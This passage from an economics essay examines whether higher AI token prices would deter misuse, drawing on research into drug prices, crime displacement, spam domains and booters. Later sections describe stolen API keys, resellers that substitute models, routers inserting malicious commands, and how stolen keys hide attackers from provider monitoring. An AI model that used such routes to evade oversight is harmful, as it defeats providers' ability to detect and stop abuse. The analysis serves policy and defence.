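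Demand responds more to price in the long run, because people need time to notice a new price and change their habits. It may respond less when the product is better. In one experiment, the price elasticity of demand was −1.97 for low-grade marijuana and −1.11 for higher-grade marijuana. If AI is similar, attackers who want the best model will tolerate a higher price than those who just need a model that can write an email.

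Unlike a drug user, who buys a final product, an attacker buys tokens as one ingredient of an attack. Suppose attackers responded to the total cost of an attack with an elasticity of −0.9. In the propaganda operation with human reviewers, doubling Fable's price adds about 2% to the cost of a post, so the number of posts would fall by about 1.8%. In the mass fraud where Fable makes up 84% of the cost, doubling its price raises the total cost by 84%, so the number of messages would fall by about 42%. These figures assume that nobody switches to a cheaper model. If attackers did switch, token sales would fall further while the attacks continued, so a price rise could look far more effective in a provider's sales figures than it was.

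### Police and punishment

Criminals also respond to incentives other than prices. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economic research on crime, mainly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police and when people have attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when punishments become more severe.

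Chalfin and McCrary estimated how police numbers affected crime in medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010, weighting each crime by the harm it causes. They considered errors in the records of police numbers the main obstacle to a good estimate, and corrected for them. The elasticity was roughly −0.5, so 10% more police came with about 5% less harm from crime. The effect was larger for violent crime than for property crime, which is surprising if one expects thieves to be more calculating than violent offenders.

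Part of that effect may come from police arresting people who would otherwise have committed more crimes, rather than from deterrence, and token prices have no equivalent of arrest. The finding about legal jobs is closer to the economics of AI misuse, since a person with a better alternative gives up at a lower price. The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is weak, which fits Becker's estimates from the 1960s. This is another reason to think that a charge people are certain to pay for tokens may deter more than a punishment they are unlikely to receive.

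### Alcohol in Scotland

In May 2018, Scotland banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50 pence per unit (10 milliliters of pure alcohol). The law raised the price of cheap cider and spirits but hardly affected drinks that already cost more. Public Health Scotland published its final evaluation in 2023. Researchers compared Scotland mainly with England, which had no such law, and estimated that the minimum price reduced alcohol sales by about 3% and deaths caused entirely by alcohol by about 13%.

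The larger fall in deaths suggests that some heavy drinkers cut down, since light drinkers rarely die of alcohol. But the evaluation found no clear evidence that people dependent on alcohol drank less, though they are hard to survey and it could have missed a real change. Some dependent drinkers who were short of money spent less on food or bills so they could buy alcohol. A price rise may therefore deter some people who drink too much but not those who most worry the authorities. Committed attackers could likewise cut other spending to pay for a model.

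### Who is behind the average

*Marijuana and Elasticity of Demand* points out that casual users make up a large share of marijuana users but consume very little of the total. The number of users can therefore fall sharply while consumption hardly changes. Payne and colleagues cite survey data from 2001 in which regular and heavy users accounted for 71% of drug purchases.

The evidence is mixed on whether heavy users respond less to price than other users do. One American study of frequent marijuana users found an elasticity of only −0.04, so doubling the price would reduce their use by less than 3%. But a French study of 250 people who used cannabis nearly every day found elasticities of −1.7 to −2.1, among the strongest responses in the review. Heavy users are more likely to be addicted, which may make them respond less, but they also spend more of their income on the drug, so a price increase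 has a larger effect on their budget.

A hypothetical example shows what an average can hide. Suppose casual users account for 80% of malicious queries to a model and have an elasticity of −1.5. Committed users account for the other 20% and have an elasticity of −0.1, but their queries lead to 80% of the harm. If harm falls in proportion to each group's queries, a rising price has these effects:

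| Price | Casual queries | Committed queries | All malicious queries | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubled | 28 | 19 | 47 | 82 |
| Four times | 10 | 17 | 27 | 72 |
| Eight times | 4 | 16 | 20 | 66 |

The first doubling of the price cuts malicious queries by 53%, an apparent elasticity of about −1.1, but it cuts harm by only 18%. Each further doubling achieves less because most of the people who respond to prices have already left. The third doubling cuts the remaining queries by 28%, equivalent to an elasticity of about −0.5. A researcher who measured the effect of a small price rise and applied it to a large one would therefore overestimate the reduction.

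The heaviest users of drugs and alcohol usually do themselves the most harm, but the heaviest malicious users of AI may not be the most dangerous. Getting help with a weapon takes far fewer tokens than mass fraud and is less sensitive to token prices. If a provider estimated price elasticity from all the tokens that malicious accounts bought, the result would mostly reflect how fraudsters respond to prices.

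## Does added cost reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

Nosyk and colleagues could show where phishers bought their domains, but not whether higher prices reduced phishing overall. To measure how much harm a price rise prevents, researchers have to count total harm, including harm done with the alternatives, until attackers have had time to adapt. Other researchers have tried to do this for spam, terrorism, drugs, car theft and one kind of cyberattack.

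The calculation is simple:

share of harm prevented = q × (1 − d × h)

A price rise reduces total harm by q × (1 − d × h), where q is the share of the harm that stops where the price rises, d is the fraction of it that moves elsewhere, and h is how harmful it is after the move compared with before. Suppose a price rise ends 40% of the misuse at one provider, and three-quarters of that misuse moves to a weaker model, where it does half as much harm. Total harm then falls by 0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5), or 25%. If d × h is greater than 1, the price rise increases total harm.

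*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a British government report on car theft, lists five ways crime can move: to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. New security can also reduce crime in places it doesn't protect, for example because thieves overestimate how far it extends. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. A general fall in crime is easy to mistake for diffusion, so a good study needs a comparison group.

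### Spam, hijackings and painkillers

For much of 2007 and 2008, a domain name ending in .cn cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers needed few documents. On December 14, 2009, China's registry began to require formal paperwork, and the lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked what spammers did next, using three collections of spam, a blocklist, and the registration dates of 1,000 domains that spammers had advertised.

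Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. By mid-January 2010 they were registering Russian .ru names in similar numbers, and the total volume of spam had not changed. Spam kept linking to .cn sites for six weeks, apparently because spammers had stockpiled cheap names. In December, the crackdown would therefore have looked successful judged only by .cn registrations, but as if spammers were ignoring it judged only by the links.

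By March the spammers' move from .cn to .ru was nearly complete. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that of about 1,870 newly registered pharmacy domains found in spam on one day, 1,366 ended in .ru and 18 in .cn. Russia was about to require a passport copy or company papers too, and the experts Krebs interviewed expected the spammers to move again. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably hold spammers back, though every honest buyer would also pay more, and that a higher price in one place would achieve little. The price and the paperwork requirements changed together, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

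The same study covers a crackdown by one company, the registrar eNom, which agreed in September 2010 to act against illegal online pharmacies. Spammers had advertised 1,223 pharmacy domains registered with eNom. It suspended 825 of them (67%), and owners moved another 151 to other registrars. The spammers suffered real losses, but eNom had sold only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy domains in the sample, so the suspensions disabled about 6% of the total. Closing malicious accounts at one AI provider is limited in the same way, because it affects only that provider's share of the misuse.

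American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an early study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) also counted other attacks, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama, the increase offset the decrease one for one.

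A later review combined five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports that the review found about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are hardly independent. The review also counted the kidnapping of one person and the hijacking of a full airliner equally, so total harm could have fallen even if terrorists carried out as many attacks as before.

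Researchers could measure the harm from OxyContin in deaths. The prescription painkiller releases its drug over 12 hours, but people who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. This made misuse harder but still possible, and by 2014 misuse had fallen by about 40%.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared US states that had high rates of OxyContin misuse with states that had low rates. Heroin death rates in the two groups were nearly identical before 2010, but afterward they rose most in the states where misuse had been highest. Each percentage-point drop in misuse came with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010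 and 2013. They found no net change in overdose deaths, so d × h was close to 1.

Even a minority of users can cancel the benefit by switching if the substitute is dangerous enough. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% had turned to heroin, or about 23% of the whole group. The survey was small and covered people in treatment.

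Not everyone accepts that the new pill caused the heroin epidemic. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings mixed and cites research in which people had switched to heroin before 2010. The comparison between states is fairly strong evidence against that objection, because misuse of OxyContin predicted the later rise in heroin deaths while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might also stop some people from ever starting. That benefit would take years to appear, so a study of the first few years would miss most of it.

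### Car thieves

A steering lock keeps a thief from turning the wheel without the key. West Germany required one on all new cars and most new motorcycles from July 1961, and owners of older vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960 and stayed low for the rest of the decade, even though the number of vehicles grew. An earlier British study had put the fall in car thefts at 63%, but Webb corrected this because the study had included motorcycles in the 1960 figure and not in the 1963 one.

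British manufacturers agreed to fit steering locks only to new cars, starting in 1970. New cars made up 20.9% of stolen vehicles in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, so the locks protected the cars that had them. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled. Only 37% of cars in London had a steering lock in 1973, so a thief who came across one could try an older car. Total thefts rose by 42%, though they had been increasing since the 1960s, so displacement may not explain the whole rise.

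Even the German success was limited. West Germany had twice as many vehicle thefts in 1980 as in 1960, and 70% of the 1980 thefts involved mopeds and motorcycles. Small mopeds were exempt from the law, and a thief could wheel a locked motorcycle away. Some of these thieves might otherwise have taken cars, though it's impossible to tell from Webb's figures how many.

Motorcycle theft fell sharply after West Germany made riders wear helmets. A thief riding without one would now attract attention. Morgan and colleagues cite an estimate of around 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts within six years, with some thefts shifting to cars and perhaps bicycles, but not enough to offset the fall. A helmet costs very little compared with a motorcycle, but the thief had to think of bringing one, and many of these thefts must have been impulsive.

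Morgan and colleagues also studied the electronic immobilizer, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key. Manufacturers began fitting it around 1990, but in the seven countries studied it took eight to fourteen years to reach half of all vehicles. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001. In the five years after the halfway point, thefts fell by 34% to 46% in every country. The smallest fall was in the United States, which never made the device compulsory.

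Thieves switched to older cars, but not enough to cancel the reduction in theft. Some of the most committed thieves turned to more harmful methods, such as breaking into homes for the keys or robbing drivers.

Immobilizers were probably not the only reason vehicle thefts fell. In England and Wales, the fall began in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had one. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilizers with between a quarter and a half of the fall. Their evidence on phones is simpler because protection spread quickly. In September 2013 Apple introduced a lock that made stolen iPhones harder to use, and almost 80% of iPhones had the new software within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales, which include many phone thefts, rose by 7% in the year before the lock and fell by 24% in the year after. Most other kinds of theft continued much as before.

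### How often crime moves

These cases are famous partly because their results were striking. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

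| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The benefits of crime prevention spread more often than crime moved only when researchers looked at nearby places. Across the other four types of displacement, which include changing method, crime moved in 28% of observations and benefits spread in 17%. An attacker who switches AI models is changing method, and only 49 observations covered that type.

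Distance also matters less online, where a rival AI company's website is as easy to reach as the first one. Offline, offenders prefer places they know, so displacement becomes less likely farther from the original spot, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

The 26% is a share of observations, so it does not mean that 26% of the prevented crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. They would have missed offenders who moved to another jurisdiction or to a crime that victims seldom report. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the original reduction in crime. Complete displacement therefore seems unusual, at least for local projects against ordinary crime.

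### Reductions that did not last

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

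The price returned to its old level within four months, and the other measures nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. Alpert and colleagues cite research on controls of this kind in which producers switched to unregulated ingredients. Users had responded strongly to the higher cost, but that cost lasted only until suppliers found a way around the controls.

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured attacks with decoy computers that booters unknowingly used. They compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from the trend and time of year.

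In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks ran about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks, a reduction equal to roughly 6% of a year's attacks. Two years earlier, a large hacking forum had closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks. When police took down the largest single booter in April 2018, the effect was smaller and lasted three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police.

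The decoys could detect only one family of attacks. From March 2019, the booters' own published totals were growing again, but the decoys recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues think booters had switched to methods the decoys could not detect. A researcher with only the decoy data would have overestimated the police's success.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing the domains of 48 leading booters, about half of those in operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of these booters came back, typically within a day. Their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but customers had other booters to choose from. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, and part of that drop may have been a normal Christmas dip. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, the number of attacks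 hardly changed.

### Why the results differ

Whether a measure reduces harm or moves it elsewhere depends largely on how many of the alternatives it covers. West Germany put locks on nearly every car, while China's registry controlled only one of hundreds of domain endings. Morgan and colleagues describe a case from Mexico in which one car model came with a hidden tracking device in one state. Thefts of that model fell there and rose in neighboring states, where it had no tracker.

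Switching also takes money or effort. A spammer could buy a new domain for almost nothing. Collier and colleagues cite a study of customers who had paid a large booter through PayPal, which then cut off payments to such sites. Only 11% of those customers switched to Bitcoin, though it was not especially hard to get. The inconvenience drove the rest away from that booter, but they may have gone to another that still took PayPal, so the figure doesn't measure how many stopped attacking.

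Added difficulty deters casual offenders more than committed ones. People dependent on OxyContin turned to an illegal and more dangerous drug, while many joyriders seem to have stopped stealing cars. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that improved car security reduced joyriding sooner and more sharply than theft for resale, and that crime fell disproportionately among adolescents. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who steal for money to look for another crime with a similar reward. It expects people who act on emotion to do so less often.

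The time offenders need to adapt also varies widely. Booters needed a day to set up a new site, and methamphetamine producers needed a few months to restore the price. Most car thieves never found a way around the immobilizer, even after decades. The length of an effect also depends on whether the defender keeps adding obstacles. Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning would-be booter customers that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries increased, but the effect ended after the advertisements stopped.

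### Raising the price of AI

If one AI provider raised its price, attackers could open accounts with a competitor in minutes. They might have to rewrite some instructions and find new ways around the safeguards, but for most scams and propaganda this would take little work. Most attackers would probably switch, much as spammers moved from .cn to .ru domains. The exceptions would be attackers who need something only the first provider's model can do, and casual users who would give up rather than look for another service.

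If all the frontier providers, the companies with the most capable models, raised their prices, attackers would lose their best substitutes. Competitors that agreed on prices would risk breaking antitrust law, so a tax is more realistic. Attackers could still use open-weight models or stolen accounts, much as Britain's rule for new cars left older cars unprotected. Those cars were eventually scrapped, but people can keep copies of an open-weight model indefinitely, and developers keep releasing better ones.

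Attackers who switch to a worse model may do less harm, depending on the task. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Opus 4.6 produced far fewer working exploits than Mythos Preview. If a price rise forced an attacker to use a model that much weaker, it would prevent most of the harm even if the attacker kept trying. A fraud crew that switched models might lose only the few victims who noticed the clumsier writing.

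A tax on AI chips and rented computing power would cover more of the alternatives, because open-weight models need hardware too. But attackers could still use chips they already owned, much as spammers used up their stock of .cn names, or run small models on ordinary computers. The tax would also have to be very high to deter scammers. At Doubleword's price for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the output tokens for a million scam messages cost $36, so a hardware tax that doubled the price would add only another $36. China's registry, by comparison, had raised its lowest price 69-fold.

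The following figures are invented, but they show how these differences could work out. They assume that harm is proportional to use.

| Where the price rises | Misuse that stops there (q) | Part that moves (d) | Harm after moving (h) | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 60% | 95% | 100% | 3% |
| All frontier providers, for scam messages | 40% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| All frontier providers, for finding software flaws | 40% | 90% | 20% | 33% |
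| All models, through a very high hardware tax | 20% | 30% | 50% | 17% |

The single provider's price increase reduces misuse on its own service the most but prevents the least harm, because attackers can easily switch to other services. The hardware tax drives away fewer attackers, but most of those who stop using AI can only go back to working by hand.

Displacement can also make attackers harder to catch. Leicht hoped that expensive inference would push them toward companies that monitor their users. But if only those companies raise their prices, some attackers will instead run open-weight models on their own machines.

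## Do attackers pay the listed price?

Most of the calculations so far assume that attackers pay what the provider charges. But an attacker who uses someone else's account pays nothing for tokens, and one who buys from an unofficial reseller may pay a small fraction of the listed price. Both could keep using the same model after a price rise, so they would give up less than attackers who switch to a weaker one.

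### Stolen and resold access

Some cheap access comes from criminals who steal paying customers' accounts and API keys (the codes that let software use a model) and use or sell them. Other sellers collect free trials and promotional credits under false pretenses, or resell subscriptions against the provider's terms. Buyers often can't tell how the access was obtained. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the first reports of stolen AI access to May 2024 and the first clear commercial marketplace for it to early 2026.

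The security company Okta spent several months investigating underground sales of AI access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that sellers sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price, and that one service had nearly 900 active users. One victim, a software architect, received a $25,000 bill for unauthorized usage, and an organization was billed nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a third victim, an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits.

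Okta recommends its own account security products as a remedy, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Three large losses are also weak evidence of the typical loss. The discounts are easier to confirm because sellers advertise them. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, the service with nearly 900 users charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Qian's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found that Chinese resellers usually charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens.

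Some unofficial access to AI models is free. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that turn the free access offered by 64 AI services into an API for other software. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. The researchers counted projects, not users or tokens, so how much AI use passes through them is unknown.

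### What buyers get for their money

Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers in late 2025, using a method that identifies a model from patterns in its answers. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers did not match the advertised model. In a test on services the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of those that ran the advertised model.

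Not all of these resellers were cheap. One charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of a small open-weight model. The same reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Price did not predict how much accuracy a buyer would lose, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a connection.

Even when resellers supply the right model, it may perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% when the researchers bought it from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced the model's hidden reasoning to save money.

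*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared answers from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with official ones. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than 95% of the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, versus only two of the ten that charged 95% or more. A difference that large between the two groups would arise about 7% of the time if price had nothing to do with it. Through the worst of the cheap resellers, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

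A different answer does not prove that the reseller switched models, because extra instructions can also change what a model writes. The test can also miss real substitution. When Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected it only 4% of the time. They also retested most of the services 11 to 18 days after the first test, and six showed significant differences both times. Others passed one test and failed the other, so passing once is weak evidence that a service would pass again a week later.

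Some resellers also inflated the token count. For the same request, five resellers counted at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official API did, and one counted almost 60,000 more. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems among ten commercial services that sell several companies' models through one API, including undisclosed model substitutions and charges that differed from the announced prices.

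None of these samples is random. Wu and colleagues left out resellers that accept only cryptocurrency, which criminals probably prefer. The share of criminal buyers who get the wrong model could therefore be higher or lower than these tests suggest.

For simple work, a reseller's discount saves money even when many of the answers are useless. A scammer who pays 10% of the listed price and can use half of the answers pays 20% of that price for each useful one. At a 70% discount, buying from the provider becomes cheaper only if less than 30% of the reseller's answers are useful. For hard work, a weaker model can cost the buyer more than the discount saves. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 90 times as many tries per exploit as Mythos Preview. If a reseller secretly substituted a model that much weaker, a buyer with a 90% discount would spend nine times as much per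 exploit as they would using the real model at the listed price.

### How the list price affects theft and resale

Suppose Anthropic raised Fable's output price tenfold and resellers kept offering the same discounts. The prices per million output tokens would be:

| Source of access | Now | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 | $400 |
| Reseller at 70% off | $12 | $120 |
| Reseller at 90% off | $4 | $40 |
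| Account the attacker has stolen | $0 | $0 |

The resale price would be one to three times the old list price, so an attacker who had been paying Anthropic could switch to a reseller and face at most a threefold increase instead of a tenfold one. The smaller increase could keep some attackers using AI. The hypothetical ransomware gang with a $1 million campaign would hire a human expert if AI became more than 4.5 times as expensive, so it would give up AI at Anthropic's new price but not at the reseller's. If Anthropic doubled its price instead, resellers would charge $8 to $24, and the attacker would pay less than before.

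If the listed price rose tenfold, an attacker who already bought from a reseller at a discount would still pay ten times as much, for example $40 instead of $4. Only an attacker using a stolen account would be unaffected. Nosyk and colleagues suspected that higher prices would not affect phishers who pay with stolen credit cards either.

A higher list price can also make theft more profitable. Suppose a thief uses a stolen account to sell 100 million output tokens at 80% off before the owner notices. At Fable's current rate, the owner is billed $4,000 and the thief takes in $800. If the price rose tenfold, the owner would be billed $40,000 and the thief would take in $8,000. More people would then find it worthwhile to steal accounts, and the owner, or a provider that forgave the bill, would pay a cost meant for attackers.

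Kirk also argues that the incentive to steal access grows as AI becomes more expensive. He bases this on how thieves can be expected to behave and does not compare the number of thefts before and after a price change. Not all prices have been rising, either. OpenAI cut two of its rates in July 2026, although customers' bills can still rise if they use more tokens.

### What limits the supply

Nobody has shown that the 70% to 90% discount would hold after a large rise in listed prices. Resellers' own costs might hardly change, and competition could then keep resale prices near today's, so the discount would grow. But the discount would shrink if many more buyers wanted cheap access and resellers could not find enough to sell.

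Much of the supply is fixed in dollars, so it covers fewer tokens when prices rise. A $100 promotional credit buys 2.5 million output tokens at $40 per million, but only 250,000 at $400. A reseller who depends on such credits would need ten times as many to serve the same customers. A price increase would not automatically shrink free allowances that are set as a number of messages, though the provider might well reduce those too.

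Spending caps limit theft in a similar way. If the stolen account in the example had a $5,000 cap, the thief could sell all 100 million tokens at the current price but only 12.5 million at the higher price. The thief's income would grow from $800 to only $1,000 instead of $8,000, and the owner would lose $5,000 instead of $40,000. Whether a higher price encourages theft therefore depends a good deal on how many customers set a cap. Okta reports that some providers also limit the damage by logging out affected users and removing their payment cards.

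Working keys may be fairly scarce. Okta found 24 valid API keys for AI services in a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, or about one for every 245 computers. But criminals had given this batch away to attract paying customers, and they may keep the most valuable data for those customers. The batch also contained many unexpired login sessions, some of which may have given access to AI accounts.

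Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. Qian thinks the market is more durable than its individual sellers, because different businesses specialize in different parts of it and can replace a closed account within hours. An interruption of a few hours would hardly bother someone with a dozen questions to ask, but it could ruin a project in which AI agents have to work for days.

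Resellers may also fund the discount by selling records of buyers' requests, all of which pass through the resellers' computers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records, for example as training data for other models, but Qian could not verify this.

Attackers take a serious risk when they buy from a seller who can read their plans for a fraud or a break-in, because the seller can blackmail them, sell the plans or go to the police. Some sellers also steal from their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 intermediary services in which 9 inserted malicious commands into the model's output and 18 misused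 login details that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from the resellers they tested, but they sent only harmless requests and gave the resellers nothing worth stealing.

### Ordinary customers and attackers

Many buyers of resold access are not attackers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Qian lists students, professors, software developers and companies among the resellers' customers there. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a commentary on Qian's article, cautions that the article relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence of ordinary use. They found 187 research papers whose authors had used the 17 resellers, and most of those authors worked in places such as China where providers restrict access. The size of the resale market is therefore a poor measure of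 misuse, and no one has published an estimate of how many of its customers are criminals.

Some attackers have avoided the listed price by using stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks for a month in spring 2026, using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks while they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit.

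In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal stole API keys from an AI company and switched to them automatically, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. State-linked groups also limit their spending. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia and used software to pool AI accounts and share their cost. According to the report, attackers also subsidize their operations by abusing free trials.

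These cases do not show that a higher price would have stopped the attacks if theft had been impossible. The Russian-speaking criminal had been using other keys before stealing the AI company's, and had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from an earlier victim. Someone earning sums like that could probably have paid for the tokens. Free access may have mattered more to the activist, who worked alone and was not after money. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers steal access.

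Stolen keys appealed to attackers because they saved money and also hid who was using them. The provider's records show the key's owner as the customer, which weakens Leicht's argument about monitoring. The provider still runs the model and can refuse a dangerous request, but it may not know who sent the request, and closing the account also cuts off the victim. Resellers cause a similar problem, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the reseller's customer.

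Stolen keys did not give these attackers access to every model they wanted. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. Anthropic also found no use of Fable or Mythos models in any of the break-ins it described. The attackers used older and weaker models already on general sale.

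## How long does a cost barrier last?

An attacker who can't afford to run a model, and can't steal access to it, may only have to wait for the cost to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year.

The figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which identifies the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 1/725 of the cost. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games.

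### From a price rise to a delay

Suppose an ability costs P today and its price falls 13-fold a year. After t years it costs P/13^t. If every provider multiplies its prices by k and keeps them that much higher, the ability costs kP/13^t instead. That price is back at P when 13^t equals k, so:

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln 13

A cost barrier lasts about 3 months if the price doubles, 11 months if it rises tenfold and 22 months if it rises a hundredfold. Each further tenfold rise adds only another 11 months.

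A tenfold price rise would delay some attackers by less than 11 months. Running a thousand agents that each generate a million tokens costs $40,000 at Fable's rate, and would cost $400,000 after the rise. An attacker with $5,000 would have to wait almost 10 months for the current price to fall far enough, and more than 20 months for the higher price to do so, so the rise would delay this attacker by the full 11 months. An attacker with $100,000 could start today at the current price, but would have to wait about 6 months after the rise. An attacker with $500,000 could start immediately at either price.

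The formula uses a steady rate of price decline, but prices don't fall steadily. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A price barrier therefore shrinks fastest for the newest abilities, which are the ones people worry about most.

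Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with a scale of ability built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how the price per token changed across the whole market for models of equal ability. Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest way to reach a score and counted the cost of a whole answer. The choice of rate makes a large difference to the delay:

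| How fast the price of an ability falls | Price doubles | Price rises tenfold | Price rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year (newly reached scores) | 2 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold a year (average for the cheapest option) | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold a year (two years later) | 5 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| 40% a year (list prices across the market) | 16 months | 4.5 years | 9 years |

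An attacker can pick the cheapest model that does the job, so the 13-fold figure is probably a better guide than Zhu's, which applies to someone who keeps buying from the same part of the market. Zhu also could not establish that the cost of completing a task had fallen, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's dataset.

Zhu's results also suggest that a minimum price per token would do little to preserve a barrier. The listed price of any one model hardly changes. All of the fall in cost that Zhu measured came from better models, which are released at about the same price as the ones they surpass. An attacker who kept paying $40 per million tokens would still get a more capable model each year.

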